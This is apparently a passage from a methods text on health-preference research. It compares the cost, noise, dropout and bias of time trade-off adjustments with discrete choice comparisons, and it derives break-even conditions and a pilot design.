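Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2022), in *Completing the time trade-off with respondents who are older, in poorer health*, analysed 534 face-to-face interviews from the Norwegian EQ-5D study. Among people who finished, the introduction to the time trade-off took a median of 10.2 minutes. The ten trade-offs that followed took 12.3 minutes, or about 74 seconds each. The introduction takes the same time however many questions follow, and with ten questions it nearly doubles the time per answer.

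Interviewers need preparation too. According to *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, each interviewer had 2.5 days of training and completed ten test interviews of approved quality. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Russia* reports up to 25 test interviews per interviewer. Reviewers in that study rated an interview as poor if the interviewer spent less than three minutes explaining the task with an example about living in a wheelchair.

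Each Norwegian respondent received a gift card worth about 30 euros, and the researchers set aside at least 90 minutes per interview. If an interviewer's time costs 30 euros an hour, the gift card and interview together cost 75 euros per respondent. The ten trade-offs account for only about 6 euros of this.

Moving adjustments online saves the interviewer's wages but can produce poorer data. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports that earlier studies had found online adjustments unworkable. *A time trade-off study to determine health-state utilities of transplant recipients* cites comparisons in which people who worked alone online gave poorer data than people with an interviewer. Its own online respondents had a video and a practice task, but the researchers still had to exclude a relatively high proportion of answers.

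Video calls seem to work better. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* found no differences between in-person and online interviews, and *The EQ-5D-3L valuation study for Bermuda* used interviewers based in Trinidad and Tobago. Researchers can therefore save on travel, but probably not on interviewers.

Other kinds of numerical answer are cheaper. In the 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues, scoring items took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparing them. (The 2014 version gave a ratio of about 3.6 for spelling and distances. The 2015 version also lists an error rate of 20% for scored distances, down from 46%, so the earlier figures may have made scores look too slow and too noisy.)

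### Dropout and fatigue

Dropout rates from separate surveys are weak evidence about the formats, because the setting matters so much. People are less likely to quit with an interviewer in front of them, however hard the question. Many people abandon online surveys of comparisons. *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences* reports dropout of 26% and 20% in two surveys, and 63% and 71% of respondents remained after the researchers also removed those who answered too fast. In *Estimating a Preference-Based Value Set for the Mental Health Quality of Life*, 72% remained. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, which used interviewers, reports losing only three of 150 interviews, two because they ran over 50 minutes and one because the respondent objected on religious grounds.

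The Norwegian study allows a fairer comparison because the same people were given both formats. Twenty-nine failed to complete the trade-offs and 12 failed to complete the comparisons, but only one person failed to complete both. Of the 82 respondents over 65, 15 (18%) failed to complete the trade-offs, compared with 3% of younger respondents. The true difference may be larger, since local contacts had recruited people they considered suitable.

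Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, gave people with diabetes comparisons of glucose monitors and a swing-weighting task. In swing weighting, respondents rank the improvements a product could offer, give the most important one 100 points, and score the others relative to it. Like an indifference adjustment, it measures the size of a preference. More people dropped out during swing weighting (165) than during the comparisons (101). Those who finished rated the comparisons easier to understand, giving them 4.7 out of 6 and swing weighting 3.9.

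*What matters most to patients with multiple myeloma?* found a similar pattern, with 4% leaving during the comparisons and about 13% during the swing weighting stages. But in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, more than 65% of lung cancer patients found both tasks easy. That paper also describes comparison experiments as potentially complex and costly to administer.

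People who stay may become less careful. Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, gave 1,799 people in the UK 15 comparisons each. According to their model, the standard deviation of the noise was about 9% higher in the second five answers than in the first five, and 15% higher in the last five than in the first five. Near indifference, information is inversely proportional to the square of this standard deviation, so the last five answers gave about 25% less information than the first five. All 15 gave as much information as 13 answers as precise as the first five, which is a small loss if recruiting another person is expensive.

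Jonker and colleagues found no fatigue over 21 comparisons, perhaps because they inserted a few background questions after the seventh and fourteenth. In the designs without planned overlap, people answered the first three comparisons less consistently than later ones. More than half of those who left during the comparisons did so in the first three. Pay may also affect how many people leave. These respondents received less than one euro each, while an earlier survey of 28 comparisons in a better-paid scientific panel lost only 1%. None of these studies measured how noise changes over a series of adjustments.

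### The break-even gap

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the size of a preference gap. Let $c_a$ be the cost of a usable adjustment and $c_c$ the cost of a usable comparison. The cost ratio is $k = c_a/c_c$, and the noise ratio is $r = s_a/s_c$. An adjustment gives information $1/s_a^2$, and a comparison gives $w(d)/s_c^2$, where $w(d)$ is the function derived earlier for a gap of $d$ units of comparison noise. Dividing each by its cost shows that the adjustment gives more information per euro if

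$$k\,r^2\,w(d) < 1$$

Since $w(d)$ falls as the gap grows, there is usually a break-even gap beyond which adjustments are the better buy. The last column of the table applies to the tenant, whose comparisons have a noise of 100 euros:

| Cost ratio $k$ | Noise ratio $r$ | Break-even gap, in units of noise | Chance of picking the better option at that gap | Break-even gap for the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
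| 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 90% | 130 euros |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 99% | 225 euros |
| 1.1 | 1 | none: adjustments are better at every gap | – | – |
| 1.1 | 2 | 1.6 | 95% | 163 euros |

For the tenant's gap of 160 euros, adjustments that cost three times as much as comparisons still give more information per euro if both are equally noisy. If adjustments are twice as noisy, comparisons give nearly three times as much information per euro as adjustments do. Noise matters more than cost because the condition contains the square of $r$, so doubling the noise in adjustments has the same effect as quadrupling their cost.

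The largest possible value of $w(d)$ is 0.637, so adjustments are better at every gap if $kr^2$ is below 1.57. If the researcher can bring every pair close to indifference by adding money or using adaptive comparisons, adjustments are better only if $kr^2$ is below that same limit. In that case, with a cost ratio of 3, comparisons would be better even if adjustments were no noisier.

A cost ratio of 1.1 matches the upper end of what Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported informally. The times in Hardisty and colleagues' second study suggest a ratio of roughly 2 to 4. A noise ratio of 1 is optimistic. The York experiment gave a median of about 2.1 for certainty equivalents, although direct adjustments between two options might differ. With a noise ratio of 2.1, the break-even gap is 2.2 units of noise at a cost ratio of 2.4 and 2.5 units at a cost ratio of 4.3. These gaps are only a rough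 guide because the inputs come from different kinds of question.

Shah and colleagues derived a related rule for choosing between scores and comparisons. It depends on the two noise levels and the range of values, but not on the number of items or answers. The rule compares the two methods at equal numbers of answers, so it doesn't account for the cost of an answer. Its constants are also too loose to show exactly where one method becomes better than the other.

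Population surveys need a further correction because people's preferences differ. Suppose tenants prefer A by 160 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 200 across individuals, and each person answers once. Response noise is 200 euros in adjustments and 100 in comparisons. Adding the variances gives a total spread of 283 euros for adjustments and 224 for comparisons, so the effective noise ratio falls from 2 to 1.26. But the average gap also falls relative to the spread for comparisons, from 1.6 to 0.7. With a cost ratio of 3, the break-even gap rises from 225 euros to about 380.

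Gaps that large may be rare in such surveys. In Bansback and colleagues' data, respondents split about 80 to 20 even on pairs that differed by more than four quality-adjusted life years. That split corresponds to a gap of only 0.84 units.

### When respondents are expensive

Recruiting, paying and instructing a respondent costs an amount $F$ that doesn't depend on how many questions follow. If a respondent answers $m$ questions in either format, the effective cost ratio is

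$$k' = \frac{F/m + c_a}{F/m + c_c}$$

Suppose a comparison takes 10 seconds, an adjustment takes 30, and each person answers ten questions. If recruiting a person costs as much as 10 minutes of answering time, it adds the equivalent of 60 seconds to the cost of each answer. An adjustment then costs 90/70, or about 1.3, times as much as a comparison, down from 3 times. With equal noise, adjustments become better at every gap. If adjustments are twice as noisy as comparisons, the break-even gap falls from 2.25 to about 1.75 units.

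As $F$ grows, the ratio approaches 1, and only the information per answer matters. This supports Sriwastava and Reichert's recommendation to use indifference statements with experts, who are few and hard to recruit. But the argument assumes that respondents limit the number of questions they answer. If an expert offers half an hour and is willing to make three comparisons in the time one adjustment takes, the ratio is still 3. The case for adjustments is stronger if experts dislike repetitive questions, tire after a certain number of them, or have only a few relevant pairs to judge.

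Rare-disease researchers face the same shortage. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, a study plan for haemophilia, listed a low minimum sample size and suitability for an unsupervised survey among its criteria for choosing a method. *Different diseases, different needs* found the indifference points of patients with inherited storage disorders through a series of comparisons, raising the hypothetical risk of gene therapy until patients chose the current treatment instead.

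Fixed costs can also favour comparisons when only adjustments need an interviewer. A Norwegian interview with ten trade-offs cost 75 euros. If an online respondent costs 5 euros in total and makes 21 comparisons, one trade-off costs about as much as 31 comparisons. Even with equal noise, a trade-off would then give more information per euro than a comparison only beyond 2.7 units.

### What the researcher needs to know

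So far, the aim has been to estimate the size of a gap. A researcher who just wants to pick the better flat for the tenant needs to know only the gap's direction, and one comparison is enough when the gap is large. That comparison reveals almost nothing about how strongly the tenant prefers one flat, but the decision doesn't depend on that.

When the gap is small, a comparison often gives the wrong answer, but the mistake costs little. If the true gap is 20 euros and she relies on one comparison, she chooses the worse flat 42% of the time and loses about 8 euros a month on average. The average loss peaks at only 17 euros a month, when the gap is about 75 euros. A single adjustment with the same noise does no better, and a noisier one does worse.

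Bansback and colleagues' survey shows the same pattern. The majority chose the option with the lower estimated value in 12 of 120 pairs. The two values were very close in all 12 of these pairs, and the majority was narrow in 11.

Other decisions require the size of the preference. A landlord deciding whether to charge 100 or 200 euros more for flat A learns little from knowing that the tenant prefers A at equal rents. A health service weighing pain relief for one group against longer life for another needs both benefits on one scale. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, the English EQ-5D study, used time trade-offs alongside comparisons to provide such a scale. Comparisons that include money or duration can also measure size, so a researcher who needs the size can still use either format.

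### When bias outweighs the saving

The cost condition counts only random error. Suppose adjustments are off by $b$ euros on average and comparisons are unbiased. If the budget would buy $N$ comparisons, it buys $N/k$ adjustments, and the adjustments have the smaller expected squared error if

$$b^2 < \frac{s_c^2}{N}\left(\frac{1}{w(d)} - k\,r^2\right)$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the budget grows, but the bias doesn't. With a cost ratio of 3 and equal noise of 100 euros, the largest bias at which adjustments are still better is:

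| Budget, in comparisons of one pair | True gap of 160 euros | True gap of 300 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 euros | 47 euros |
| 3,000 | 2 euros | 15 euros |
| 30,000 | 0.6 euros | 5 euros |

With a gap of 160 euros, even a small bias cancels the saving. At 300 euros it takes a larger bias, but comparisons may also be biased there. If the researcher assumes the wrong noise curve, the estimate can be off by about 72 euros, as in the earlier example, which is more than any bias in the table. More comparisons won't correct this error.

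In Whichello and colleagues' study, results from the two formats differed by far more than the sampling error. Monthly cost accounted for about 53% of total importance in the comparisons but 17% in swing weighting, where the standard error was about one percentage point. More than half of the participants gave at least two features the same number of points, which suggests that swing weighting understated the differences in importance, although the study can't show that the comparisons were right.

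### A pilot before choosing the format

Researchers already run pilots to improve their comparisons. Jonker and colleagues used 200 people per sample, and Whichello and colleagues used 99, then replaced a choice among three options with two simpler questions in a row. A pilot can also show which format to use. About 40 people from the target population and ten typical pairs would be enough for a first estimate:

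1. Have each person adjust every pair twice, several days apart, and make 20 comparisons between the same options with various amounts of money added. Randomise which format comes first.
2. Record the cost of each format, including instructions and any interviewer, and divide it by the number of usable answers. If a comparison takes 10 seconds and 90% are usable, while an adjustment takes 30 seconds and 75% are usable, $k$ is 3.6.
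3. Estimate the noise in adjustments from the differences between repeated answers, and the noise in comparisons from how quickly choices change as the added amount rises. If everyone is about equally noisy, 400 repeated adjustments and 800 comparisons give each figure to within about 5%.
4. Estimate the typical gap from the adjustments, after removing their noise. If stated gaps centre on zero with a standard deviation of 250 euros and the noise is 150, the true gaps have a standard deviation of 200, because $250^2 - 150^2 = 200^2$.
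5. Check for bias by offering people some pairs at the exact amount they named earlier. If the formats agree, about half should pick each option.

In this example, suppose the noise in comparisons is 100 euros, so $r$ is 1.5 and $kr^2$ is 8.1. The break-even gap is about two units of noise, or 200 euros, and about 31% of pairs have a larger gap. The researcher could use adjustments for those pairs and comparisons for the rest. If the researcher can bring the pairs with larger gaps close to indifference by adding money, comparisons are cheaper for them too, because 8.1 is far above 1.57.

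Suppose also that 60% of people still pick flat A at the rent they named as their indifference point. If the comparisons are unbiased, the rents they named are then about 46 euros too low on average. For a pair with a gap of 300 euros, adjustments remain the better choice only if the budget for that pair covers fewer than about 290 comparisons.
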